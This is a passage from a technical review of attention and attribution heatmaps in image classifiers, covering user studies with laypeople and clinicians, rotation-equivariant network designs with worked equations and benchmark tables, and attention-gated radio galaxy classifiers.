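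Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of network, map and fill, and that anyone who deploys a heatmap should report all three. Their results on product photographs show that judging a map by eye is no substitute for measuring its faithfulness. Of the four maps designed for each network, the transformer's rollout had the worst deletion score, but an inspector choosing by eye would probably have picked it because it overlapped most with the actual defects.

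## Studies of people who are shown attention maps

A heatmap can also be judged by what its readers can do with it. A radiologist might be no better at noticing the network's mistakes when she sees a faithful map, or might find a tumour she had missed because an unfaithful map happened to point at it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and very little of it concerns attention weights. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image classifiers. Attribution methods appeared in 37 studies and attention maps in two.

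### Predicting a bird classifier's mistakes

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) started from Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights in text models often disagree with gradients. They tested whether attention maps help laypeople even on tasks where the weights do match the importance of features. They chose image classification because earlier studies had reported such a match there, but they did not check it on their own network.

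That network was VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention weights. The five "attention based" explanations were Grad-CAM, its forerunner CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (which passes the class score back through the layers). All five are attribution methods, so the study is about heatmaps in general rather than attention maps specifically.

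Akula and Zhu recruited 180 people with no background in computer vision from their university's psychology subject pool and assigned them at random to nine groups. Every group saw photographs of birds with the network's predictions. Five groups also saw one of the heatmaps, and one group saw nothing more. The other three saw explanations of a different kind:

- TCAV estimates how much a named concept, such as stripes, counts towards a class.
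- CEM identifies what in the image supports the label and what would have to be absent.
- CVE, a counterfactual method, shows what change to the image would have led to a different label.

The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly. *Justified positive trust* is the percentage of the network's correct answers that a participant expected to be correct, and *justified negative trust* is the percentage of its errors that the participant expected to be errors. *Reliance* is proportional to the sum of the two. This sum is 100 + 0 for someone who always expects the network to be right and about 50 + 50 for someone who tosses a coin, so only a person who can tell the network's correct answers from its errors gets well above 100.

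Neither trust nor reliance differed significantly between any of the five heatmap groups and the group without explanations. TCAV and CVE did significantly better than the heatmaps. Akula and Zhu do not report the scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the heatmaps.

They do print the participants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9:

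| Rating | CAM | Grad-CAM | LIME | LRP | SmoothGrad | TCAV | CEM | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Sufficient | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 5.95 | 7.9 |
| Right amount of detail | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Confidence | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Understandable | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
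| Accurate | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The heatmaps (the first five columns) did very badly in the top three rows, but the differences in the bottom three were not significant. People apparently found the heatmaps about as easy to understand as the other explanations, but not very useful. This may be because the maps left out what the participants needed. For example, a bright patch on a bird's head shows where the network found evidence, but not whether it took the beak for a finch's or a sparrow's.

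In another experiment, participants compared the reliability of VGG-16, the weaker AlexNet and the stronger ResNet-50, using only images that all three had classified correctly. CVE helped most, TCAV and CEM helped somewhat, and heatmaps helped no more than having no explanation. In repeated sessions with only eight people, Akula and Zhu also found that reliance grew more slowly with heatmaps than with no explanation.

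In a study that Ud Din's group considers the most rigorous in its review, Mertes and colleagues assigned 118 people without medical expertise to counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The evidence shows that laypeople got little measurable help from heatmaps in working out when a network would fail, but it doesn't show that attention "cannot be an explanation".

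### Diagnosis with and without a heatmap

Even clinicians, who know what the highlighted tissue means, may gain little from a heatmap. Ud Din's group describes an experiment in which Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the network's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap, an attribution map, raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. When the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were mistakes.

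Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a network that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each looked at X-rays of the arm or hand from three examinations, decided whether anything was wrong, saw a heatmap, decided again, and then saw the network's prediction and its confidence. Rainey and colleagues call the heatmap an attention map, but they produced it with Grad-CAM.

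Participants' overall accuracy barely changed after they saw the heatmap (52.2% to 52.8%) and rose to 60.6% after they saw the network's prediction. On examinations that showed an injury or disease, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap, then rose to 72% after the prediction. When the network was wrong, the heatmap did not help participants notice the error. Their accuracy fell from 62% to 59% after the heatmap and to 58% after the incorrect prediction. Viewing conditions were poor, with 43% of participants using a phone, so the absolute figures are weak evidence of accuracy in hospital practice. Everyone also saw the heatmap before the prediction, which makes it hard to compare their effects.

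In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists reading mammograms consulted the heatmap frequently, and often before they looked at the AI's suggestion, but still followed the suggestion. Their diagnosis was correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers designed the heatmaps by hand instead of computing attention or attribution maps from a real network, so the result concerns how people use such pictures, whatever their source.

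Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a benefit in experiments that included radiologists searching 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, although only seven of the images contained one. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap together with the network's certainty improved radiologists' accuracy on suspicious breast lesions by 2.8%. The heatmap alone did not improve it, and the radiologists considered it the least useful form of help. (The study calls it an attention heatmap and describes it as showing the model's activations.)

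Clinicians often like heatmaps. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, had 15 pathologists rate five attribution methods on prostate cancer slides. Most found the explanations helpful, and Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was rated highest. But the researchers had picked slides on which the network was generally accurate, so the study didn't test whether the pathologists could catch its errors. In Ud Din's review, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust reported an increase, but more trust is not an improvement when the network is wrong. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit, both with protocols designed for that purpose.

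### Radiologists and a real attention gate

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues showed radiologists maps from an attention gate like the one Schlemper's group designed. Their network detects distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases, in MRI scans, and labelled 95% of the images correctly. The gate uses the overall context from one convolutional network to weight the fine detail from another. Features from both networks also reach the final classifier without passing through the gate, so the map cannot fully explain the decision.

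Seven radiologists marked the diseased muscle on five scans and then assessed the maps. On average, 30% of a map's total brightness fell inside the outline that a senior radiologist had drawn. The equivalent figures for the seven radiologists' own markings ranged from 48% to 97%. A few called a map "fairly useful", but others complained that the highlighting was "very broad and generic", and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. The maps may have made the radiologists trust an accurate network less than they should have, but the study had no comparison group that saw the network without the maps.

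The radiologists' doubts about the maps may have been justified. When the researchers blurred regions of the scans in order of their brightness on the map, starting with the brightest had almost the same effect on the predictions as starting with the darkest. The radiologists' opinions could not have shown this. Whether a map agreed with an expert also depended on the expert. For one scan, 84% of the map's brightness lay inside one radiologist's marking and none of it inside another's.

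A second study used maps that combine attention weights with gradients, which makes them attribution maps. In *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict from MRI scans and clinical data whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Expert physicians scored how well each map agreed with their own understanding of the case. The researchers then measured how much each prediction varied when they altered the input slightly, and used this to estimate how likely the prediction was to be correct, first without the agreement scores and then with them. Adding the scores had no significant effect on the estimates, although it should have improved them if physicians agree more with the maps of reliable predictions. The researchers warn that superficial explanations could lead physicians to rely on uncertain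 predictions.

### What an expert's agreement can show

Developers often take it as reassuring when a map highlights the area an expert would expect. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, for example, treats Grad-CAM maps that fell on the nuclei and granules of cells as a sign that its model was valid. But the map may not be faithful, in which case nothing can be learned about the network from its position. Even a faithful map shows only a location, and a good cue and a bad one can be in the same place. For instance, a network that recognised a collapsed lung by the drain inserted to treat it would produce a map inside the chest, where a radiologist would expect it.

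Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Jin and colleagues, explain why experts cannot close the first gap. An explanation has to be judged against the network's own decision process, which a radiologist cannot observe, whereas a diagnosis is judged against the patient's actual condition, about which a radiologist knows a great deal. Agreement therefore measures plausibility, whether the experts are radiologists or astronomers.

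Agreement can still be weak evidence that a network is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four out of five networks are sound, meaning that they use genuine signs of disease, and one uses a spurious cue. If the map falls on the lesion for 90% of the sound networks and 80% of the unsound ones, seeing such a map raises the odds that a network is sound from 4 : 1 to only 4.5 : 1. If the map falls on the lesion for just 10% of the unsound networks, the odds rise to 36 : 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often flawed networks also produce sensible-looking maps, and a developer can't learn that from maps of a network that seems to work.

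Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, make the best case for consulting experts. They argue that a classifier that detects tumours accurately has presumably learned what tumours look like, so in obvious cases a faithful map should match a pathologist's expectations. Their own results only partly support this. Integrated Gradients highlighted individual tumour cells and looked reasonable, while attention rollout put confusing bright dots on the background of tissue slides, yet rollout scored better on the deletion test (0.44 against 0.65, where lower is better). But the map that showed the tumours most clearly, from a method called ViT-Shapley, also had the best deletion score, 0.19.

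Attention maps can also fail to reflect a change in how a network decides. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared a standard vision transformer with one trained to align with human attention. The training greatly changed the gradient-based maps, but the attention rollout maps correlated nearly equally with the human maps in both networks (0.39 for the standard one and 0.38 for the aligned one). Knights's retraining, by contrast, moved the rollout maps closer to human gaze.

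A radiologist might trust a label if the map falls on the right part of the body. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a version of this rule by computer, without human readers. They measured how strongly each attribution map concentrated on the expected region of the chest, for 303,768 decisions by each of two networks at three sites. The network's confidence already gave some warning of errors, and adding the map's position never improved the error detector's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between a well-placed map and a correct label reversed from one hospital to another.

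A badly placed map should be more informative than a well-placed one, because a faithful map can show that a network relies on a spurious cue. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* suggests that pathologists could audit a model by checking whether its maps highlight, for instance, a tissue fold or a scanner artefact. This only works if people notice the problem and change their decision. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in 13 US states who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and images. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations marked regions of the image, so they were attribution maps.

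According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3%, and the explanations did not make up for the loss, even though the maps showed clinicians evidence of the bias. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

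## How a network is built so that its attention map turns with the image

Explanation equivariance is easier to establish than faithfulness because a developer can prove from the design of the layers that the attention map will turn with the image. The proof requires every step from the pixels to the attention weights to be equivariant, and ordinary convolutions are not equivariant to rotation.

### One filter in every orientation

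A convolution applies the same filter at every location, so shifting the image shifts the features with it. Turning the image has no such simple effect. Take a 2 × 2 filter that adds the top two pixels and subtracts the bottom two, and a patch that becomes another patch after a clockwise quarter turn:

```
patch     turned patch
3  1      0  3
0  0      0  1
```

The filter gives 4 for the patch and 2 for the turned patch, although the content is the same.

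Cohen and Welling's solution, in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, was to apply each filter in every orientation of the group. For quarter turns, one learned filter then produces four feature channels:

| Filter responds to brightness at the | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Turned patch | 2 | 4 | −2 | −4 |

The lower row contains the same numbers as the upper one, moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. In symbols, the response at location *p* in orientation *r* to an image *f* is

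$$y(p, r) = \sum_{p'} f(p')\,\psi\big(r^{-1}(p' - p)\big)$$

where $\psi$ is the filter. Turning the image by *u* replaces $f(p')$ by $f(u^{-1}p')$. Substituting $p' = us$ in the sum gives

$$y'(p, r) = \sum_{s} f(s)\,\psi\big(r^{-1}u(s - u^{-1}p)\big) = y(u^{-1}p,\; u^{-1}r)$$

So the response moves to its new location and into a different orientation channel, but its value stays the same.

From the second layer on, the filters also have one slice per orientation, and turning a filter turns each slice and moves it to the next orientation's position. This lets the network learn combinations such as "an edge along the top next to an edge down the right side" and recognise them at any angle. Adding equivariant features together preserves equivariance, as does setting negative values to zero. Adding a bias term also preserves it if all orientations of a feature share the same bias.

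Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, described a wider family of networks that includes this design. A feature can be a list of numbers that change places when the image turns or, for example, a small arrow that moves and turns with the image. For each kind of feature, they worked out which filters preserve the required behaviour. When they tested the list type on rotated and mirrored digits, the error stopped falling once the network used about 8 to 12 orientations.

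A network could discard orientation immediately by taking the largest of the four responses after every layer. Cohen and Welling tried this on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. The error rate was 5.03% for an ordinary network, 3.21% for one that discarded orientation after every layer and 2.28% for one that kept it until the last convolution. Discarding orientation early loses the angle between neighbouring features, which often distinguishes one shape from another.

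### The attention gate

An attention gate needs one number per location, so it has to discard orientation at some point. Let *u* again be a turn or reflection, and let the matrix $\rho_u$ move the feature channels to their new places. If the layers before the gate are equivariant, turning the image changes the gate's inputs, the features *x* and the gating signal *g*, to

$$x'(p) = \rho_u\,x(u^{-1}p), \qquad g'(p) = \rho_u\,g(u^{-1}p)$$

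The gate multiplies both by learned matrices, adds the results and sets negative numbers to zero. These steps preserve the pattern if reordering the channels before multiplying by the matrices has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. The resulting vector *h* then satisfies $h'(p) = \rho_u\,h(u^{-1}p)$.

The vector $\psi$ (here the gate's own, not a filter) then combines the entries of *h* into a score. If it has the same weight for every orientation of a feature, the order of the channels makes no difference, so $\psi^\top \rho_u = \psi^\top$ and

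$$q'(p) = \psi^\top \rho_u\,h(u^{-1}p) + b_\psi = q(u^{-1}p)$$

With negative numbers set to zero, the four responses in the table are (4, 0, 0, 2) before the turn and (2, 4, 0, 0) after it. Equal weights of 1 give a score of 6 both times. Weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) give a score of 4 before the turn and 2 after it, so the bright spot would move to the right place but change in brightness.

Taking the largest response also works, since it is 4 both times. *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes a more flexible option for networks that outline regions. The network learns a single flat filter that combines the orientation channels into one map, and it turns that filter to match each channel.

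The last step turns scores into attention weights. A sigmoid treats each location separately, so it cannot disturb the symmetry. Softmax and range normalisation use the whole image:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{e^{q(p)}}{\sum_s e^{q(s)}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha(p) = \frac{q(p) - \min q}{\max q - \min q}$$

A quarter turn only rearranges the scores, so their total, minimum and maximum stay the same. In all three cases $\alpha'(p) = \alpha(u^{-1}p)$, so turning the image turns its attention map the same way. The gate multiplies all orientation channels at a location by the same weight, so its output is also equivariant and further layers can follow. Astronomers have built a radio galaxy classifier around these gates.

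### Self-attention on four patches

For a transformer, let *X* be the table of tokens, with one row per patch. Suppose for now that turning the image reorders the rows of *X* without changing their contents. On a 2 × 2 grid, a clockwise quarter turn changes the order of the patches from A, B, C, D to C, A, D, B, so $X' = PX$ with

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

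The queries and keys come from *X* row by row, so they change order in the same way, and

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^\top P^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) = PAP^\top$$

The softmax works within rows, so reordering the rows and columns does not affect it. With invented weights, the matrix before the turn might be:

| From / to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
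| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

After the turn it is:

| From / to | C | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Patch C still gives half its attention to patch A, wherever the two patches are. The layer's output becomes $PAP^\top PV = PAV$, because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, so the next layer receives its tokens in the new order. The class token stays in place, and the weights in its row move with the patches. Attention rollout is reordered in the same way, since $(PA_2P^\top)(PA_1P^\top) = PA_2A_1P^\top$.

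The result also holds if the tokens have orientation channels that change places. The query and key channels change places in the same way, and the dot product sums the products of matching entries, so the score stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) uses this as the general recipe for equivariant attention.

### What breaks in an ordinary vision transformer

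In an ordinary vision transformer, turning the image also changes the contents of the tokens. One cause is the patch embedding, which multiplies the pixels of each patch by a fixed matrix. This is a convolution that moves a whole patch at a time, so turning a patch can change its output, as with the earlier filter. With that filter's weights, the patch would get a 4 before the turn and a 2 after it.

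The other cause is the position embedding. The network adds the vector for "top left" to patch A before the turn and the vector for "top right" afterwards, so the token would change even if the patch itself looked the same after the turn.

*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the patch embedding equivariant by applying its filters in every orientation. Patches that quarter turns move onto one another, such as the four corners, share one position vector. A 14 × 14 grid then has 49 different position vectors instead of 196. On a 2 × 2 grid, all four patches share one vector, so the position embedding carries no information about position.

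Ông and Bökman's less restrictive condition allows each corner to have its own vector, as long as the vectors transform into one another in the same way as the corners. For example, the vectors could be (1, 0, 0, 0) at the top left, (0, 1, 0, 0) at the top right, (0, 0, 1, 0) at the bottom right and (0, 0, 0, 1) at the bottom left.

Some transformers, including Swin, encode the relative position of two patches by adding a number to their attention score. Fu and colleagues use the same number for any two pairs of patches whose relative positions match after a rotation or reflection, so "one to the right" and "one below" get the same number.

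### The designs

Romero and several co-authors developed the main earlier designs, which Romero (2024), in *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases*, brings together. The earliest applied attention to orientations instead of locations. Romero and Hoogendoorn (2019), in *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks*, observed that the parts of a face occur at certain angles to one another, and that an upright face never has a horizontal nose. Their network weights the orientation channels at each location, using a learned matrix that relates the orientations to each other. An unrestricted matrix could learn to favour "upright" and so destroy the symmetry. To prevent this, each row has to repeat the row above, shifted by one place:

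$$\begin{pmatrix} a&b&c&d\\ d&a&b&c\\ c&d&a&b\\ b&c&d&a \end{pmatrix}$$

This leaves four numbers to learn instead of sixteen. The error rate fell from 2.28% to 2.06% on images of rotated digits, and from 8.84% to 7.68% for one type of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. But these weights would make a poor heatmap, because the method rescales them so that the largest weight at every location is 1, and a plot of the largest weights would be equally bright everywhere.

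A follow-up in 2020, attentive group convolution, added attention to locations. Romero shows that it amounts to a sequence of group convolutions and operations on single numbers, all of which are equivariant. In 2021 Romero and Cordonnier presented an equivariant form of self-attention that encodes the relative position and orientation of any two features. It must recompute these encodings in every layer.

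Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, removed position encodings altogether. Their network computes queries, keys and values by group convolution, which already takes account of what lies next to what. They compared it with the earlier designs on PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,000 small images of breast tissue that a classifier has to label as tumour or healthy:

| Design | No turns | Quarter turns | Quarter turns and reflections |
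|---|---|---|---|
| Group convolution | 84.07% | 87.55% | 88.36% |
| Attentive group convolution | – | 88.66% | 89.12% |
| Romero and Cordonnier's self-attention | 83.04% | 83.44% | 84.76% |
| REViT | 86.4% | 90.38% | 90.75% |

Building in the symmetry improved every design that was tested with and without it. The gain was more than 4 percentage points for group convolution and REViT, and less than 2 for the older self-attention design. Even without rotation symmetry, REViT beat the best version of that older design, so part of its lead comes from the convolutions.

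REViT gives a separate weight to each combination of location and orientation, so its attention map should sum the weights over all orientations. A map of the "upright" weights alone would not turn correctly, because rotating the image moves those weights into another channel. The transformer from Fu's group has a single weight for each pair of patches, so it avoids this problem.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

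Two of the groups also trained their networks on ImageNet from scratch. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the equivariant networks have both rotation and reflection symmetry.

| Network | Ordinary version | Equivariant version |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, tiny | 74.28% (6 million parameters) | 74.57% (7 million) |
| Fu and colleagues, small | 78.23% (22 million) | 78.69% (17 million) |
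| Fu and colleagues, base | 77.18% (87 million) | 80.28% (38 million) |
| Fu and colleagues, Swin-Tiny | 80.99% (28 million) | 81.10% (31 million) |
| Same, rotations only | 80.99% (28 million) | 82.07% (28 million) |
| Zaheer and colleagues, REViT | 72.08% (22 million) | 79.27% (18 million) |

The two largest gains are due in large part to weak baselines. The ordinary base-size network of Fu's group did worse than its small one, which suggests that the training did not suit it. REViT's lead of 7 points is over a small transformer that scored 72.08%, whereas Fu's group got 78.23% from a transformer of the same size. The remaining gains are mostly below half a point, except for Swin-Tiny with rotations only. Still, the table shows that a network can guarantee its map's symmetry without losing accuracy, even on photographs, most of which have a clear right way up.

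Building in rotations requires more computation. For the same number of parameters, a network with quarter turns has half as many learned filters per layer but four channels per filter, so it has twice as many channels and needs about four times as many multiplications. Zaheer and colleagues counted 29 million operations for a small REViT without turns, 116 million with quarter turns and 233 million with eight orientations. Romero and Cordonnier's design needed twice as many with quarter turns, and 162 MB of memory in training instead of 36 MB.

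The benefit of built-in symmetry may depend on the amount of training data. Ông and Bökman trained very small transformers, with at most half a million parameters, to classify aerial photographs. With a tenth of the training data, the network without built-in symmetry did clearly worse than the others, but with all of it, the networks were practically indistinguishable. A larger symmetry group was not always better. When training data was limited, a network with three rotations and their reflections slightly outperformed one with six.

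### What a single head can still compute

Ông and Bökman proved that requiring the queries, keys and values to be equivariant does not reduce the set of equivariant functions that a single-head attention layer can compute.

The proof starts by giving the layer several copies of a single token. The weighted average of identical values is that value, whatever the weights are, so the step that computes the values must itself be equivariant. The proof then uses sequences with two different tokens to show that the attention scores must be the same before and after a turn. Apart from a bias term, the scores depend on the learned query and key matrices only through their product, $M = W_Q W_K^\top$, so this product must treat all orientations alike. An equivariant layer can produce the same scores by computing its queries with *M* and using the unchanged tokens as its keys.

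It follows that if a single-head layer's output is equivariant for every possible sequence of tokens, its attention map must also turn with the image, unless the values do not depend on the input at all. With several heads this need not be true, because two heads could swap roles when the image turns, making their combined output equivariant even though neither head's own map is. In Ông and Bökman's networks, every head is equivariant by itself, so each head's map turns with the image.

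They also proved that, for a fixed architecture, a network with a larger symmetry group can never represent more functions and can usually represent fewer. Any network with all eight symmetries of the square can be rewritten as one with only the four rotations, but the reverse is generally not possible.

### Where the guarantee becomes approximate

On a square pixel grid, the proofs hold exactly only for quarter turns and the matching reflections, because other angles require interpolation between pixels. A 45-degree turn also cuts across a transformer's patches, so no matrix *P* describes the result. Ông and Bökman built a version with hexagonal patches, for which 60-degree turns are exact.

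Zaheer and colleagues measured the error by comparing the features of a turned image with the turned features of the original, just before the classification step. These are the average absolute differences:

| Network and images | Quarter turns | Multiples of 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, digits | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| REViT, digits | 0.000015 | 0.019 |
| REViT, breast tissue | 0.000044 | 0.040 |
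| REViT with striding, breast tissue | 0.043 | 0.065 |

The tiny errors in the first column are consistent with rounding. At 45 degrees the error is about a thousand times larger, but still far smaller than the ordinary transformer's, which was not trained on turned copies. REViT predicted the same digit in 99.4% of cases at multiples of 45 degrees, compared with 80.1% for the ordinary transformer.

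Striding, which keeps only every second location, can stop the attention map from turning exactly with the image, even for a quarter turn. In a row of four pixels numbered 1 to 4, it keeps pixels 1 and 3. After a half turn the order is 4, 3, 2, 1, and the same rule keeps pixels 4 and 2. A row of five causes no problem, because the rule keeps pixels 1, 3 and 5 either way. The breast tissue images are 96 pixels wide, an even number, and striding made REViT's error for quarter turns as large as its error for 45-degree turns without striding. Fu and colleagues solve this by turning the features of each orientation back to a common position, discarding the unwanted locations there and turning the rest forward again.

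Small filters add another error. In a 3 × 3 filter, the corner pixels are 1.41 times as far from the centre as the side pixels, so the filter cannot be turned by exactly 45 degrees. With so few pixels, a pattern that varies quickly around the centre can also look like one that varies more slowly. Weiler and Cesa therefore leave out the patterns that vary too quickly.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GMR-Conv*, tested how much these errors affect accuracy. They trained networks on upright CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on rotated ones. The accuracy of a network with group convolutions for quarter turns fell from 94.1% to 40.3%, only slightly above an ordinary network's 38.4%. On tissue images, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.8% with group convolutions and to 87.3% with the ordinary network.

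Du's group instead used filters made of smooth concentric rings, which look nearly the same from every angle. Their network's accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 75.8% on the photographs and from 95.6% to 95.2% on the tissue. Training it on the tissue images used 6.2 GB of memory, compared with 22.8 GB for group convolution. The network may be less accurate on upright photographs because such filters cannot detect which way an edge runs, which is their main drawback.

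Rotating a square image by 45 degrees also pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves blank areas. Losing a location's score this way can change the whole map under softmax or range normalisation, but it has no direct effect on the other weights under a sigmoid. Suppose three locations have scores of 0, 1 and 4, and the 4 is in a corner. Range normalisation gives them weights of 0, 0.25 and 1. If the rotation cuts off that corner, the remaining weights are 0 and 1, so the weight of the location that scored 1 rises from 0.25 to 1 although nothing there has changed.

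### When orientation carries meaning

A fully rotation-invariant classifier must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same probabilities, so it cannot reliably tell a 6 from a 9. Orientation can also matter in ordinary scenes. Romero and Hoogendoorn reproduce a blurred picture of a street in which people see a car and a pedestrian, although the pedestrian is the same shape as the car, turned by 90 degrees.

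Symmetry can still help when the images have a right way up. In Cohen and Welling's experiments on CIFAR-10, building in quarter turns and reflections reduced the error rate of one network from 9.44% to 7.59%. Edges and textures occur at all angles even in upright photographs, so the network benefits from sharing filters between orientations. Weiler and Cesa recommend reducing the symmetry in deeper layers. The early layers can have every rotation and reflection, while the later ones, which process larger parts of the image, keep only reflections or no symmetry.

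A developer who does this can still have an equivariant attention map, because the proof for the gate involves only the layers that supply its inputs. The gate could highlight the loop of a 6, and the highlight would move with the loop after a half turn, while the later layers change the label to 9. This works only if the gating signal also comes from layers with full symmetry. In the gates that Schlemper's group designed, the signal comes from a deeper layer, so the developer would have to keep the symmetry at least up to that layer.

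## The radio galaxy classifiers, with and without built-in symmetry

Radio astronomers have tried attention gates with and without built-in symmetry on the same task and images. A radio galaxy has no correct orientation, so rotating its image should rotate the attention map and change nothing else. Any other change comes from the network or the pixel grid.

### Two kinds of galaxy

The supermassive black hole at the centre of a radio galaxy drives jets of charged particles out in opposite directions. The jets glow at radio wavelengths and often end in broad clouds called lobes. According to *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2025), the shape of the jets probably depends on both the galaxy and its surroundings, so astronomers sort radio galaxies by shape to study the underlying physics.

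The usual scheme for classifying radio galaxies, which Fanaroff and Riley proposed in 1974, compares the distance between the brightest regions on either side of the centre with the total length of the source. If the distance is less than half the length, the galaxy is an FRI (edge-darkened), and its jets fade outwards. If it is more than half, the galaxy is an FRII (edge-brightened), often with compact "hot spots" in its lobes. For example, a source 100 pixels long is an FRI if its brightest regions are 30 pixels apart and an FRII if they are 80 pixels apart.

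*MiraBest* (Porter and Scaife, 2023) describes the standard collection of images for this task. It contains 591 FRI galaxies, 631 FRII galaxies and 34 hybrids that look like an FRI on one side and an FRII on the other. The astronomers Miraghaei and Best labelled them by eye and marked each label as confident or uncertain, with nearly a third of the FRI and FRII labels marked uncertain. When Porter and Scaife compared several catalogues, 15 of the 541 galaxies that appeared in more than one were labelled FRI in one and FRII in another. Some of the images that a network appears to misclassify may therefore be mislabelled.

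Each image is 150 × 150 pixels. Porter and Scaife set everything fainter than a noise threshold to zero, so most of each image is blank. They also rescaled each image to the same maximum brightness, because FRII galaxies are brighter on average and a network could otherwise have classified by brightness instead of shape. They left unrelated background sources in the images because future surveys will contain them too.

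### A network that classifies only from its gates

The network that Bowles and colleagues built in 2020 has eleven convolutional layers and up to three attention gates. The gates work at different scales:

| Gate | Grid of locations | Features per location | Pixels behind each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 × 37 | 32 | 46 × 46 |
| 2 | 75 × 75 | 16 | 20 × 20 |
| 3 | 150 × 150 | 6 | 7 × 7 |

The last column follows from the sizes of the filters and pooling steps. All three gates take their gating signal from the coarsest layer, where each feature covers 82 × 82 pixels. The network sums each gate's weighted features over the whole image, and the classifier receives only the resulting 32 + 16 + 6 = 54 numbers.

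The network has about 101,000 learned parameters, whereas an earlier radio galaxy classifier has 250,000. It did about as well on that classifier's data (88%, compared with 89%). On MiraBest, it classified 84% of the test galaxies correctly, or 92% when Bowles and colleagues trained and tested it only on galaxies with confident labels.

Because the classifier is so simple, it is possible to work out exactly what each location adds to a class score. Let $x_{ijk}$ be feature *i* at row *j* and column *k*, and let $\alpha_{jk}$ be the attention weight there. For one gate, the sum over the image is

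$$f_i = \sum_{j,k} \alpha_{jk}\,x_{ijk}$$

In the group's main design, a linear layer turns each gate's sums into two class scores, and another linear layer combines the scores from the three gates. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so each feature has a single overall weight $w_i$ for a given class. The gate's part of the class score, apart from a constant, is therefore

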